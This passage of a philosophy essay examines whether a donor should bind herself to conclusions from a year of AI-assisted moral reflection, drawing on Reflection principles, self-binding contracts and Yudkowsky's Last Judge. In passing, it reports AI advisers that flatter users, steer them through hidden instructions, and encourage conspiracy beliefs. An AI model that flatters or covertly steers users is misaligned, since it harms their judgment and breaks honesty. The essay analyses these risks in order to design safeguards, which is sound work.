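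Lang's answer is *co-reasoning*. The adviser asks what the user used to believe, what she felt when she heard the advice, and whether she has met demands like this before. Both must give reasons, and the adviser asks for more when a change is large, sudden and poorly explained. It doesn't overrule her, but it updates its models only after she has made a case. If she feels she has betrayed herself, that suggests weakness, while feeling like a stranger to her old ideals suggests a real change. These clues can mislead. Huckleberry Finn feels guilty for helping Jim escape from slavery, and an adviser that relied on his guilt would have told him to turn Jim in.

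Such an adviser could also create the values it claims to detect. If Mara believed it knew her better than she knew herself, she might accept a false description of her ideals and then live up to it. Lang thinks the risk is greatest for people who consult the AI constantly, defer to it and have few other people to talk to. By default, Lang would limit the adviser to plain text and facts presented with as little slant as possible. Lang also argues that nobody can coherently use a personalised adviser to submit to an AI that disregards her perspective, even if she believes it knows more about morality than she does. Mara's clause telling the trustees to ignore her objections is uncomfortably close to this kind of submission.

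### What the trustees could check

Mara's satisfaction with the adviser would tell the trustees little, since people in the experiments preferred the model that flattered them. They would do better to keep a full record of the year and look for signs that don't depend on whether they like her conclusion:

- Whether anyone chose the destination beforehand. The trustees should see the adviser's hidden instructions and find out what its developers rewarded in training. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, the instructions gave the steering away at once, while participants' ratings of the chatbots did not. Clean instructions aren't proof of neutrality, because training can produce a bias that nobody wrote down.
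- Whether she could pause, change direction or leave, and what happened when she tried. She should also have gone on talking to other people.
- Whether the adviser's claims were true and what it left out. Fact-checkers can test a sample of the claims. Finding the gaps takes someone who knows the case for hospitals well.
- How often it told her she was right, compared with how often informed people would have done so, and whether it ever made her consider someone else's point of view.
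- Who did the judging. The record might show her weighing arguments, or it might show her asking more and more often what she ought to think.
- Whether the reasons fit the size of the change. A sudden reversal after one moving conversation calls for more explanation than a gradual shift after months of evidence. Still, a single fact can sometimes justify a reversal.
- Whether the new view holds up elsewhere. She could take a few weeks' break, then argue it out with a critic and with an adviser from another developer. If she still holds it, the first adviser's presence wasn't all that sustained it. But Hackenburg and colleagues found effects that lasted a month, so a short break won't clear away everything that steering has done.

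## Do the conditions for self-binding hold when reflection changes the judge?

Suppose the trustees review the record of Mara's year and find no sign that the adviser steered her. They would know that the adviser behaved well, but not whether they may overrule Mara if she objects to paying. Her contract copies Odysseus's contract with his crew, but the crew had a reason for ignoring him that the trustees may lack.

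### Which self judges better?

Pelc asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. They can trust the one who gave the first order, because he warned them that the song would spoil his judgment. Mara, by contrast, expects a year of careful thought to make her a better judge of how to spend the money than she is today. If she is right, the trustees should give more weight to what she says at the end of the year than to what she said at the start, even if she then tells them not to pay.

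The most sensible explanation for telling the trustees to ignore her later objections is that she trusts her later reasoning but not her nerve to act on it. Her nerve could well fail, but only if she is unwilling to do what she concludes she should. If the objection is itself her conclusion, the trustees would be ignoring the judgment she set out to get.

Mara might also object early, if the adviser predicts the conclusion after a few weeks. She would then be neither a better nor a worse judge than when she signed. She would have the same values and one more piece of information, and the contract would penalize her for acting on it. Reading a report about fish needn't disable her judgment the way hearing the Sirens disables Odysseus's.

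Philosophers of probability have studied when people should defer to their own later opinions. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, which despite its name isn't about moral reflection. If P₀ is a person's confidence now and P₁ is her confidence later, then for any claim A

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

In Demski's terms, she should endorse all her future opinions, adopting each one as soon as she learns what it will be. Critics objected with cases like that of Ulysses, who can foresee that his later opinions will be bad. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, replied with a more general rule, that a person's present opinion should fall within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to hold. Something is wrong with a weather forecaster's method, for example, if at six in the evening he announces a 50 per cent chance of rain, although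 every overnight update the method allows would bring the figure below 20 per cent.

Van Fraassen illustrates the same problem for values with a boy called Pierino, who thinks one block is worth three marbles but knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. He would sell three marbles for one block now and buy them back later for nine blocks, losing eight blocks overall. One way to avoid this loss is to regard one of the valuations as a mistake. Ulysses assumes that his later valuation will be the mistaken one, while Mara suspects that her present one is.

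Her suspicion is not decisive, because later opinions can be worse even when nobody is ill. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) gives several examples. A drug will make someone 99 per cent sure that she can fly by flapping her arms. A magician called Persi is so eloquent that he can convince anybody that he knows how a coin landed. At a fictional university, all the professors think people may choose what to believe, and a few years there would probably turn an agnostic into a believer in God. The people affected should not adopt these later beliefs now. Briggs concludes that someone should treat her future self as an expert only if she is certain that this self will have learned only truths and drawn the right conclusions from them. If she is nearly certain, she should come close to doing so.

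Mara is betting that her later judgment will be better, but she knows it could be worse. Her adviser might turn out to be a Persi, and a year that changed what she counts as a good reason would resemble the case of the invented university.

It is even less clear when to defer to later preferences. In a footnote to *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall suggests that a person should try to adopt her future values now if she expects to judge values better later, and disregard them if she expects to judge worse. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that even a perfectly reasonable later preference may give a person no reason to share it yet. For example, someone who likes challenging authority may know that the army reserves would make her respectful and tough, and glad of both, but that isn't a reason to enlist. Beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the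 same, but reasonable preferences depend partly on whom a person loves and who she has become. If Harman is right, Mara's later concern for fish counts as a discovery only so far as it rests on reasons that were already good when she signed.

### What the crew had to go on

Odysseus's crew and the staff who detained Jessica knew enough to reasonably ignore a refusal, but Mara's trustees know much less.

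People who commit in advance to AI-assisted reflection have some idea of what could go wrong. Perhaps Mara once decided to give away a tenth of her income and never did, so she knows from experience that she backs out. But she has no experience of being led astray by a year with an AI adviser. Standing and Lawlor defend psychiatric contracts for people who have already been through relapses. By that standard, Mara is entitled to guard against her own timidity, but she knows too little about the danger of being led astray, which could do far more harm.

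Odysseus also knew that the threat would make him beg for release. Mara has predicted only that she may object to a strange conclusion. Because that prediction fits cowardly and wise objections equally well, it can't help the trustees tell them apart. A protective commitment does better here because she can say in advance exactly what she is afraid of giving up.

It also matters whether the impairment will pass. Fright often does, so the trustees could wait a few months and ask Mara again. If she still refuses once the shock has worn off, fright becomes a less likely explanation. But a lasting change in her values isn't an impairment, and waiting won't let the trustees ask her earlier self about it.

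The trustees' biggest practical difficulty is that the only sign that they should ignore Mara's objection is the objection itself. Jessica's staff, by contrast, could check whether she was sleeping and how much she was spending before they considered whether her refusal was wise. Mara could fix this by naming another sign in the contract, such as refusing to pay while admitting that she thinks she ought to.

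The trustees also need some values that Mara held when she signed and still holds when she refuses, just as today's Nora and tomorrow's Nora agree that 15 is more than 10. If Mara's values are unchanged, the question is whether her signature or her refusal expresses them better. After a deep change, she may share only a few values with her earlier self, such as respect for careful thinking, and the trustees would have to show that those few support the contract.

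### Why being glad later proves so little

When Jessica recovered, she said the staff had been right. Mara may say the same about her trustees, but her approval would be much weaker evidence that they were right.

*Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) examines the thought "you'll be glad I did it", which parents use to justify piano lessons. Gerald Dworkin described parental authority as a kind of wager that children will come to see their parents' decisions as wise. Howard tests this with a supposedly true story about the Fratellinis, a family of circus clowns. An old clown told French television viewers that his father, bless him, had broken his legs in childhood to make him walk comically. The father could have predicted his son's approval, but that wouldn't have made it right to break the boy's legs.

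John Rawls raised a similar problem about a psychiatrist whose treatment makes a patient swap one philosophical belief for another. Suppose the psychiatrist justifies the treatment by saying that the patient will be glad he did it. Howard calls this a bad form of bootstrapping, because the patient's gladness is supposed to justify the treatment but would exist only because of it.

The same thing can happen to Mara. If the year improves her, she will probably judge the result by her better values and approve. If it corrupts her, she will probably judge it by her worse values and also approve. Suppose the trustees think there is a 60 per cent chance that the year improved her and a 40 per cent chance that it corrupted her, and that she would approve 95 per cent of the time in either case. Once they hear her approve, the chance that she has improved is

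(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.6

They have learned nothing. Approval is evidence of improvement only if an improved Mara is more likely to give it than a corrupted one.

The conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed contain a hint of this. In about 50 cases, people adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude had encouraged, and some acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most went on believing, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. In about 50 others, people sent personal messages that Claude had drafted, and many immediately regretted it. One explanation is that those with regrets could still judge the messages by their own standards, while the believers were relying on a picture of the world that Claude had helped to create. Sharma and colleagues could see only what people typed in the same conversation,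 so their figures don't show how common either reaction is.

Finding an adviser convincing isn't a safe guide either, as the participants steered by Teng and colleagues' chatbot showed.

If Mara had never reflected, she would probably approve of that choice too. She would still love the hospitals, and might be relieved that she hadn't become someone who gave all the money to fish. Harman points out that when a person would be glad whichever option she chose, "I'll be glad I did it" supports both options, so it can't show which one she should take.

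### Could other signs show that she has improved?

Howard thinks Rawls dismissed later approval too quickly. Everyone's values have causes, including upbringing, friends and the body. Piano lessons may cause a child to love music, but as an adult she can explain what is good about it without mentioning the lessons, in a way that would make sense to someone who never took any. If Mara can give reasons like that, her approval may be more than an effect of the process.

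The trustees could also look for signs of improvement that don't depend on what she concluded. Does she know more true things about fish and hospitals? Have her arguments become more careful? Can she put the case for hospitals so well that the people who run them would accept her account of it? An assessor could check all of this without knowing which cause she now prefers. Suppose 80 per cent of improved Maras could pass the last test, but only 20 per cent of corrupted ones. If she passes, the trustees' confidence that she has improved should rise to

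(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.86

The percentages are invented, but they show what such a test can do that approval can't.

This reply is good but limited, because the clown could also give independent reasons for his approval, such as the pleasure he gave audiences and the value of a family tradition. Howard responds by comparing how the person would feel in every relevant future, not just one. Parents deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant may find that their child would be glad as an adult either way, so neither prediction can settle the choice.

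Howard also uses Elster's idea of an *adaptive preference*, one that a person forms without noticing because her options have shrunk. With broken legs, the boy had fewer lives to choose from, so nobody could tell whether he really valued clowning or was making the best of it. The trustees should therefore ask Mara what she thinks before they send the money, because once it is gone she will have a strong reason to accept the decision.

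A deeper limit is that the signs mostly measure how well somebody thinks, and a person can become better informed and more consistent while also becoming colder. At the start of the year, Mara can judge what counts as getting better only by the standards she already has. If she values truth and fairness to the other side, she has good reason to trust a later self who is better at both. But those standards may not cover their disagreement over how much a child matters compared with a great many fish. Independent signs can show that the later self is in a better position to answer that question, but not that her answer is right.

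### When Mara is only afraid

Neither Franklin-Hall nor Howard discusses a contract like Mara's, so applying their accounts to her means extending them. Suppose that besides promising to follow the reflection, she added a protective clause requiring that at least $20 million of the $100 million go to the hospitals, whatever she concludes.

The adviser predicts that Mara will end up wanting to give everything else to help farmed fish. She finds this strange but can't find a flaw in it. She still believes that someone with her upbringing should follow careful reflection instead of her first reactions. But her parents will be appalled and people will laugh at her, so she tells the trustees not to pay.

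This is the verdict commitment's best case. Under Franklin-Hall's condition, the contract has authority if it expresses the values Mara still holds better than her refusal does. If she calmly compares her concerns, she ranks honest reflection above avoiding embarrassment. Her refusal is a failure of nerve, which is what she asked the trustees to disregard.

Even so, the trustees need evidence from Mara herself, such as her telling them, away from her family, that she wishes they would just go ahead. The consequence she fears should also be one she accepted when she signed. If she has since learned that a hospital started building a ward because of her informal assurances, she may be reluctant for a new reason and not because she has lost her nerve. Some people would still reject the contract because Mara has full decision-making capacity. But the trustees would be spending money she has already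 entrusted to them, which is a much smaller intrusion than detaining a patient.

### When she disagrees and can say why

Now suppose Mara isn't afraid of anyone. She tells the trustees she thinks the adviser is wrong to treat a child's death as one more quantity to add up. In her view, a child who might live has a claim on her that doesn't shrink because there are billions of fish. She has listened to the replies and finds them unconvincing.

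The trustees might say that Mara warned them about this. She signed because she suspected that her attachment to children's hospitals came from her upbringing, and people can usually defend what they grew up with. But if the trustees treated a good defence as a symptom of bias, nothing she said could count in her favour. Her suspicion was a reason to hear the other side, which she has now done.

When she signed, she was generally willing to follow reflection but didn't yet know what that would involve. Now she knows, and she refuses because of a value she still holds. If she now weighs the two and ranks the children above deferring to the process, her refusal better expresses what she values, so the verdict commitment has no authority here. The protective clause isn't needed, because she already wants the hospitals to have the money.

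### When she has changed her mind and can explain it

After the full year, Mara cares more about fish. She describes what she learned about how they live and die, why she stopped thinking that their strangeness made their pain matter less, and what she used to believe about the hospitals. She understands her old view well enough to find it somewhat appealing.

If she wants to pay, the trustees can follow her instructions. If she doesn't, perhaps because her views have changed again, the contract can't hold her. It would bind her to the conclusion of an inquiry whose reasoning she has since corrected.

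The protective clause raises a harder issue. Suppose Mara now wants the hospitals' 20 million dollars to go to the fish as well. She wrote the clause to prevent this, and she would have been dismayed at the change when she signed. But she can understand and appreciate the value she has given up, so she is answerable for the change. Under Franklin-Hall's Revision Model, her latest judgment replaces the earlier one. The trustees have no more right to hold her to the clause than the Russian's wife has to hold him to his youthful socialism.

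This assumes that the change was her own. Franklin-Hall mentions that freedom from manipulation may be a further requirement, but doesn't develop the point. If the record showed that the adviser had hidden everything that favoured hospitals, it would be much less clear that Mara had revised her old view, and the clause would regain some of its force.

### When she has changed her mind and can't explain it

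Suppose instead that the adviser has taken Mara through an argument of several thousand steps. Each step seemed right when she read it, but now she can't reconstruct or summarise the argument, or say which parts persuaded her. She knows only that the hospitals have stopped mattering to her. She asks the trustees to drop the protective clause and spend everything on the fish.

Is Mara answerable for this change? The patients in Franklin-Hall's examples can no longer appreciate the old value, whereas Mara may remember perfectly well why children mattered but doesn't understand the new value. Franklin-Hall explains that ordinary people are answerable for discarding a value because they can appreciate the considerations on both sides, and Mara can appreciate only one side. Don, the former bachelor, never needed an argument, but he can say what he loves about his family, while Mara can't say what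 she loves about the fish.

It is reasonable, then, to treat her concern for the hospitals as the last judgment she made for herself on the matter. The protective clause expresses that judgment, and her request to drop the clause doesn't replace the judgment with another one she understands. This gives the trustees a reason to keep the 20 million dollars for the hospitals, even though she is competent and objects.

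Her present concern still has some value, because under the Revision Model old and new values can count at the same time, as with Ms. Bell's heirlooms. So a clause covering a fifth of the fund is easier to defend than one covering all of it. Such a clause should also stop binding her if she becomes able to explain the change, because she would then be answerable for it.

None of this strengthens the verdict commitment. Mara promised to follow her own reflection, and a conclusion that only the adviser can justify is closer to the adviser's verdict than to hers. So if she became uneasy and tried to withdraw, the trustees couldn't claim that she had already agreed to that conclusion.

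### Is disgust a bias or an insight?

Real refusals may not be so easy to classify. Mara might be unafraid but unable to defend her view, and simply find it revolting that a sick child should lose out to a fish. The trustees could be dealing with a prejudice or with a value she hasn't yet put into words.

Disgust has often misled people about morality. Many people once felt it at marriages between black and white people and took the feeling for moral knowledge. But a revolutionary who has reasoned her way to mass murder should take her revulsion seriously, because long arguments can go wrong at any step, and people may feel that something is wrong before anyone finds the mistake. Gut reactions develop in familiar situations, so they may be unreliable about fish or conscious software.

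The trustees can try to find out what the feeling responds to. If it disappears when Mara learns that the donation will be anonymous, it was probably fear of what others would think. If it disappears when the hospitals get a small share, she may have discovered that she objects to abandoning the children completely. That objection is the start of a reason, which she can then test against criticism.

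Sometimes the trustees will ask these questions and still be unable to show that the contract expresses her values better than her refusal does. Her refusal should then stand, even though a great many fish will go on suffering because of it if her disgust is only a bias. The contract's authority doesn't depend on how good the result would be. A donor who gives a fortune to an opera house may be making a serious moral mistake, but that doesn't entitle her friends to spend the money for her.

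### What if the argument is too hard for her?

An AI might also find a sound moral argument that no human could follow. The protective clause would then stop Mara from acting fully on a true conclusion merely because she couldn't understand the argument for it.

People do rely on reasoning they can't follow. Mathematicians accept proofs too long for anyone to read if a trustworthy program can check every step. Moral arguments have no agreed checker, so Mara would have to rely on something more like testimony.

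In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) argues that even if a woman couldn't imagine motherhood, she could rationally decide whether to become a mother by relying on what others say about its value. Harman also considers the objection that parents are poor witnesses because they may draw the wrong conclusion from being glad that their children exist. The same worry would apply to anyone who had accepted the adviser's argument and was delighted with the result.

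Mara might have better grounds for trust. Perhaps the adviser has often changed her mind with arguments that she understood and that held up when other people attacked them. She could then say, "I can't follow this one, but I have good reasons to believe it." She would be answerable for deciding to rely on the adviser, though still not for the reasoning behind its conclusion. The stronger and more independent her grounds for trust, the weaker the case for holding her to the protective clause. If her only ground is that the argument felt overwhelming, she is in the same position as Persi's audience.

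So the clause will sometimes protect a mistake. If the argument was sound, the hospitals will receive 20 million dollars that could have done more good elsewhere. But an adviser that can find sound arguments beyond her understanding could also produce unsound ones that she can't follow either, and the two might feel the same to her.

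## What kind of commitment to reflection could be justified?

Mara could ask her trustees to make her hear both sides, to wait, or to check with somebody else before paying, instead of asking them to enforce a verdict.

### Six designs

Each arrangement in this table would bind Mara to something, but they differ in who can still stop the money.

| Design | What it requires | Who can stop the grant | Main weakness |
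|---|---|---|---|
| Finish but don't obey | Mara hears the case for each cause before any money moves | Mara | She may accept the conclusion and still lose her nerve |
| Waiting period | Nobody spends anything for three months after the conclusion | Mara, during the wait | Steering may last longer than the wait |
| Staged action | The trustees pay a small part first and look at the results | Mara or the trustees, between payments | The results can't test every moral claim |
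| Fixed limit | At least $20 million goes to the hospitals | Nobody can redirect that part | The limit may itself be a mistake |
| Independent reviewer | Someone checks how the reflection went | The reviewer | The reviewer's own values may creep in |
| Unchanged judge's veto | Someone with Mara's old values sees the conclusion first | That judge | Old values may reject a real improvement |

A commitment to finish reflecting, but not to obey the conclusion, is a procedure commitment. The trustees could enforce it by withholding the fund until Mara has heard the best case for each cause. She could still walk out whenever she liked, which Ammann thinks people should be able to do during any legitimate change of values. The contract would need a default in case she never came back. If the default were the hospitals, she could get her original wish by quitting, so a default she would find slightly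 disappointing, such as an even split, would be better.

A waiting period delays decisions driven by enthusiasm as well as those driven by fear. It should help more with fear than with steering, because the effects of steering may take longer to fade.

With staged action, the trustees might begin by spending $5 million on fish welfare. If the adviser had predicted that this would cut deaths on the farms by a fifth, the trustees could check whether it did. A correct prediction would show that the adviser understood fish farms, but not that Mara should care more about fish than about children.

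A fixed limit protects whatever Mara writes into it, including her mistakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at, Yudkowsky (2004) refused to include a bill of rights. He guessed that if he listed ten rights, at least three would be wrong. The risk of such mistakes is a good reason to keep Mara's clause narrow, and to let it lapse if she comes to reject the old value while still understanding it.

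An independent reviewer would read the record of the year and decide whether it had gone properly, much as a second psychiatrist examines a Dutch self-binding directive before a judge rules. She should do this before learning which cause won. She could order more reflection, but she shouldn't pick a cause, because the money would then be spent according to her values instead of Mara's.

### Telling revision from capture

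The reviewer needs to know what to look for. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, discusses a similar problem in AI systems, which people must be able to correct but which shouldn't accept every correction. Chang proposes a "value revision channel", a procedure through which people can update a system's rules. The channel must also protect some rules when something has foreseeably taken over the judgment of the person asking for a change. Chang calls this *capture* and uses Odysseus as the example. On this view, refusing his request to be untied from the mast protects his agency, because the Sirens' song has captured him.

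Chang suggests three tests of whether an authority is legitimate: whether it followed proper procedure, whether it is really accountable, and whether there are signs of capture. Proper procedure isn't enough, since a corrupt institution can follow its own rules. In Chang's example, an employee discovers that her institution is defrauding the public, but its chain of command forbids her to tell anyone. If a case is unclear, the system should choose a reversible holding action and refer the matter to people.

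Chang's distinction suits Mara well if she can say beforehand what capture would look like. Her contract could list the signs of steering that the trustees already know to check for, such as hidden instructions to the adviser, and let the reviewer hold the money if any turned up. But if the reviewer could decide that Mara had been captured because she now preferred fish, the safeguard would stop her from changing her mind.

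The paper contains no formulas or experiments, and Chang admits that legitimate authority is hard to identify when wrongdoers may control the institution. The paper's distinction is useful for drafting a contract, but nobody has shown that a reviewer could apply it reliably.

### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky wanted a powerful AI to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. The AI would then act on whatever these improved versions of humanity agreed on. This amounts to a verdict commitment on behalf of everyone alive. A later description, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends the plan only to someone extremely confident that they can make an AI pursue such a complicated aim.

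Because the AI would predict the result of this reflection, people could look at the result while they still had their old values. Yudkowsky considered appointing a *Last Judge*, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and either let the AI go ahead or stop it. The judge couldn't ask for changes.

Yudkowsky proposed such a bare veto because he thought anyone who could edit the outcome would be ruling the world. In his words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Someone who used the veto repeatedly to look through sixteen outcomes for a good one would in effect be choosing the future, so he suggested allowing about three attempts.

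The earlier example of Mara's fund shows how quickly this happens. Of her 100 simulated selves, 35 chose the hospitals. If she restarted whenever she got a different answer, she would have a 73 per cent chance of getting the hospitals within three attempts and 99.9 per cent within sixteen. Even allowing three attempts may be too generous.

The case for a Last Judge is that the people who designed the process may have made a mistake they can't see. Yudkowsky's general rule was to trust nothing until it has been shown to work better than the people relying on it. The judge also hasn't been through the process, so the process can't have produced her approval. When a correspondent worried that a majority might use the plan to crush a minority, Yudkowsky replied that the Last Judge would have to approve first.

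Against this, Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Many would have been horrified, and even most abolitionists would have felt disgust at marriages between black and white people. Some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to this. He thought that any future would contain something that horrified us, because things would get better.

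Yudkowsky also gave an example of how hard the judge's task might be. Suppose the future lets babies develop into strange new minds instead of growing up as humans, because that is where their own wishes lead. The judge sees grieving parents, reads wise philosophical arguments that nothing is wrong, and must decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky didn't expect this future, but he doubted he would get ten out of ten such predictions right.

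The judge also has to learn about the outcome without being changed by it, which is difficult. If she reads a one-page summary, she may recoil from something she would accept if she understood it, but if she spends a year studying the arguments, she may no longer have the old values that made her useful. The AI would probably write the summary too, and could make the same future sound wonderful or appalling.

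Yudkowsky left open whether his plan needed a Last Judge. He said that stopping before the AI was irrevocably in motion would leave humanity no worse off than before. But he also thought that other people might build a disastrous AI first, and that it might be better to keep trying than to let humanity perish, so a refusal could still do harm. Mara's hospitals would likewise lose something every month that her judge kept saying no.

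One compromise between giving the reflection full control and giving the old values a veto is a rule Yudkowsky suggested in an early part of the essay: an AI should listen more readily to distant future selves when they say "stop" than when they say "do this". If our distant descendants would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, that may be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's lives with them. Yudkowsky soon decided that rules like this might not belong in the AI's starting design, because they could make improvements too hard. Under a rule like this, Mara's trustees could pause a payment if the adviser warned of a terrible harm using an argument she couldn't follow, but still refuse to spend 100 million dollars because of a similar argument.

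### When should Mara keep an exit?

The example from 1800 shows that an unchanged judge may reject good conclusions, but she may also catch bad ones. Whether Mara should give her a veto depends on how often each would happen and how much would be at stake. Let

- p be the chance that the reflection is sound;
- a be the chance that the judge refuses a sound result;
- b be the chance that she refuses a corrupted result;
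- G be the gain from adopting a sound result, compared with leaving things as they are;
- L be the loss from adopting a corrupted one.

If Mara binds herself to the result, she can expect

pG − (1 − p)L

If the judge can refuse, Mara gets the gain only when the judge lets a sound result through, and suffers the loss only when the judge misses a corrupted one:

p(1 − a)G − (1 − p)(1 − b)L

Subtracting the second amount from the first shows that binding is better only if

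paG > (1 − p)bL

The left side is what the judge's mistaken refusals would cost, and the right side is what her correct refusals would save.

Suppose Mara thinks the reflection has an 80 per cent chance of being sound. The judge would refuse 30 per cent of sound results and 50 per cent of corrupted ones, and G, the gain from accepting a sound result, is 1. If L, the loss from accepting a corrupted one, is also 1, mistaken refusals lower the expected value by 0.24 and correct refusals raise it by 0.10, so Mara should bind herself. If L is 5, correct refusals raise it by 0.50, so she should keep the exit. The binding contract is then worth −0.20, which is worse than not reflecting at all, while the contract with an exit is worth 0.06.

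With these figures, the two contracts are equally good when L is 2.4. This value is sensitive to Mara's confidence in the process, rising to 5.4 at 90 per cent and falling to 0.9 at 60 per cent.

Who decides whether a person can leave the commitment matters just as much. This table keeps p at 0.8 and G at 1, and uses invented refusal rates for four judges.

| Who can refuse | a | b | Cost of mistaken refusals | Saving if L is 1 | Saving if L is 5 |
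|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unchanged judge | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| The same judge, if she must repeat her refusal three months later | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| A judge who is horrified by almost everything | 0.9 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| A changed judge who never refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A right to exit doesn't protect someone, however large the loss, if her values have changed so much that she would never use it. Mara might feel safe if she insists on the right to say no at the end of the year, but by then she could be unable to want to refuse. To protect her against corruption, the exit therefore has to come before her values change, or belong to someone whose values the adviser hasn't influenced.

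Requiring the judge to repeat her refusal after three months could be an easy improvement. If most mistaken refusals come from shock, she will drop many of them by then, but she should still hold most objections to a corrupted result. In the table, this makes the exit slightly worth keeping even when L is 1, though the calculation leaves out the downsides of waiting.

Splitting the payment into ten parts doesn't change the rule by itself, because it divides both G and L by ten. Stages help if the trustees learn something between them, or if they can undo a bad payment before it does much harm. An irreversible mistake has a larger L because it also removes the chance to do better later.

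Mara has to estimate G and L with her present values. If she judges the outcome by those values alone, sending everything to the fish will look like a loss even if the reflection was sound. So a "gain" has to mean an improvement by some standard she has good reason to accept, and if there is no such standard, the rule gives no answer. She can use the rule only to judge which contract is likely to turn out better. It doesn't give the trustees permission to overrule her, for the reasons discussed with the four versions of Mara. They are less likely to need that permission if she keeps the option to exit.

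On this evidence, she could reasonably agree to hear both sides, wait three months and let a reviewer inspect the record. She should keep the right to withdraw before any large, irreversible payment. She could waive that right only for refusals in which she says she still thinks she ought to pay but can't bring herself to do it.

### When a group signs

Now suppose the 100 million dollars belongs to an association with 1,000 members. Six hundred vote to follow the conclusion of a year of AI-assisted reflection, and 400 vote against. A year later, some members have left and others have joined, and a majority wants to cancel. Is the association like Odysseus, and if so, which members are the crew?

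People have long compared political constitutions to Ulysses's ropes. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza, who thought that a king's ministers obeyed him by refusing orders that broke his own fundamental laws, just as the crew obeyed Ulysses by leaving him tied. The comparison works fairly well for a king, who makes the law and later wants to break it. In a democracy, it is harder to find one person who does both.

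*Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025) traces how Elster changed his mind about whether electorates bind themselves. In 1979 Elster suggested that periodic elections could be "the electorate's method of binding itself" against its own impulses. In 2000 he called this a mistake and wrote, "Obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind."

Elster gave two main reasons. First, constitutions may bind people other than those who write them. A person who plans ahead has a part of herself that can restrain her impulses, but no group in society has a built-in claim to speak for the whole. As he put it, society has "neither an ego nor an id". Second, constitutions may not bind at all. Odysseus had a crew who couldn't hear the song, but a society has almost nobody outside it to enforce its constraints. If its members can amend the constitution, they can remove those constraints, and if they can't,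 it may trap them in a disaster.

The change in Elster's view was smaller than it sounds. In 1979 he had already noticed that each generation wants to bind its successors without being bound by its predecessors, and he concluded that no generation has a legitimate right to bind the next. He also used the comparison with Ulysses only tentatively.

The handbook chapter *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* adds that a people can't decide anything together until it has rules for making decisions. Odysseus existed before his crew bound him, but there may be no "people" with a single will until a first constitution sets out how to count votes. The association avoids this problem because it already has rules for voting.

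### Waldron's objection

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron stressed that self-binding by one person differs from self-binding by many. *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis, 2009) sets out Waldron's objections in detail.

Waldron pointed out that people in a democracy go on disagreeing in good faith even when nothing impairs their judgment. If a later majority rejects a principle that an earlier majority adopted, the balance of opinion has shifted, but that is no reason to call the earlier view the people's real one and the later view a lapse. Waldron (2006), arguing against letting judges strike down laws, likewise assumes a society committed to rights but in disagreement about them.

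The 400 members who opposed the association's contract thought the reflection was a bad idea and never saw it as a cure for their own weakness. If 150 others come to agree with them, the trustees can't dismiss the new majority's objection as the temptation the contract was meant to guard against, because most of these members never asked to be protected from it.

Waldron accepted that a society might panic, but thought a delay would deal with panic and still leave the majority in charge. His point supports a waiting period for the association much better than it supports a permanent ban on reconsidering.

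He also worried about the enforcer. Someone who gives a friend her car keys before drinking must rely on the friend's judgment about when to return them. Judges must interpret even more, because constitutions contain broad principles rather than instructions like "keep me tied until we pass the island". Rothwell replies that losing control is the whole point of handing over the keys. That is a fair reply when the drinker chose the friend, but it is less reassuring when the other guests voted to take her keys away.

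### The best case for entrenchment

*Entrenching* a rule means making it harder to change than an ordinary law. One defence of entrenchment, from Stephen Holmes's *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, is that constitutional rules can make self-government possible, much as shared rules of grammar make conversation possible. If the members of an association reopened the question of how to vote before every vote, they would never decide anything.

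Waldron answered that choosing a procedure isn't really precommitment, because it doesn't aim to rule out any particular decision. Kis develops the defence by pointing out that some procedures are more likely than others to reach correct decisions. A group that binds itself to a more reliable procedure rules out decisions that would probably be worse, and it can do this without knowing in advance what they are or assuming that its later members will be irrational.

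Kis argues that people who disagree about the right answers can still agree on which procedure finds them, by looking at evidence about the procedure itself. Kis compares direct votes by all citizens with votes by elected representatives. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 will be right about 98 per cent of the time.

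Kis objects that voters may become less reliable as the group grows. One vote among millions almost never decides the outcome, so voters have little reason to spend weeks studying a question. Representatives have the time and staff to study it, and enough influence to make the effort worthwhile. A smaller assembly can also hold a more orderly debate. Someone can find this argument reasonable without agreeing with any law the representatives have passed.

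On this argument, a member who loses under the most reliable procedure available also has evidence that the others were trying to treat her fairly. If they insisted on a worse procedure that happened to favour them, she would have good reason to suspect that they weren't. Kis adds that Waldron's worry about independent judgment would count against elected representatives too, since they also vote according to their own convictions, and Waldron approves of representative government.

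This is the strongest defence because it still holds when people honestly disagree. It would let the association entrench some features of its reflection, such as an open record, an adviser for each side and a fair hearing for opponents. It gives much less support to a rule that members must accept whatever the AI concludes. To justify that rule, they would need evidence that AI-assisted reflection leads to better moral decisions than their ordinary debates, and they would need to explain how anyone could check this. Better procedures may also appear within a few years, and a group that entrenched today's procedure because it was reliable would then have the same reason to replace it.

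### Why binding other people needs its own justification

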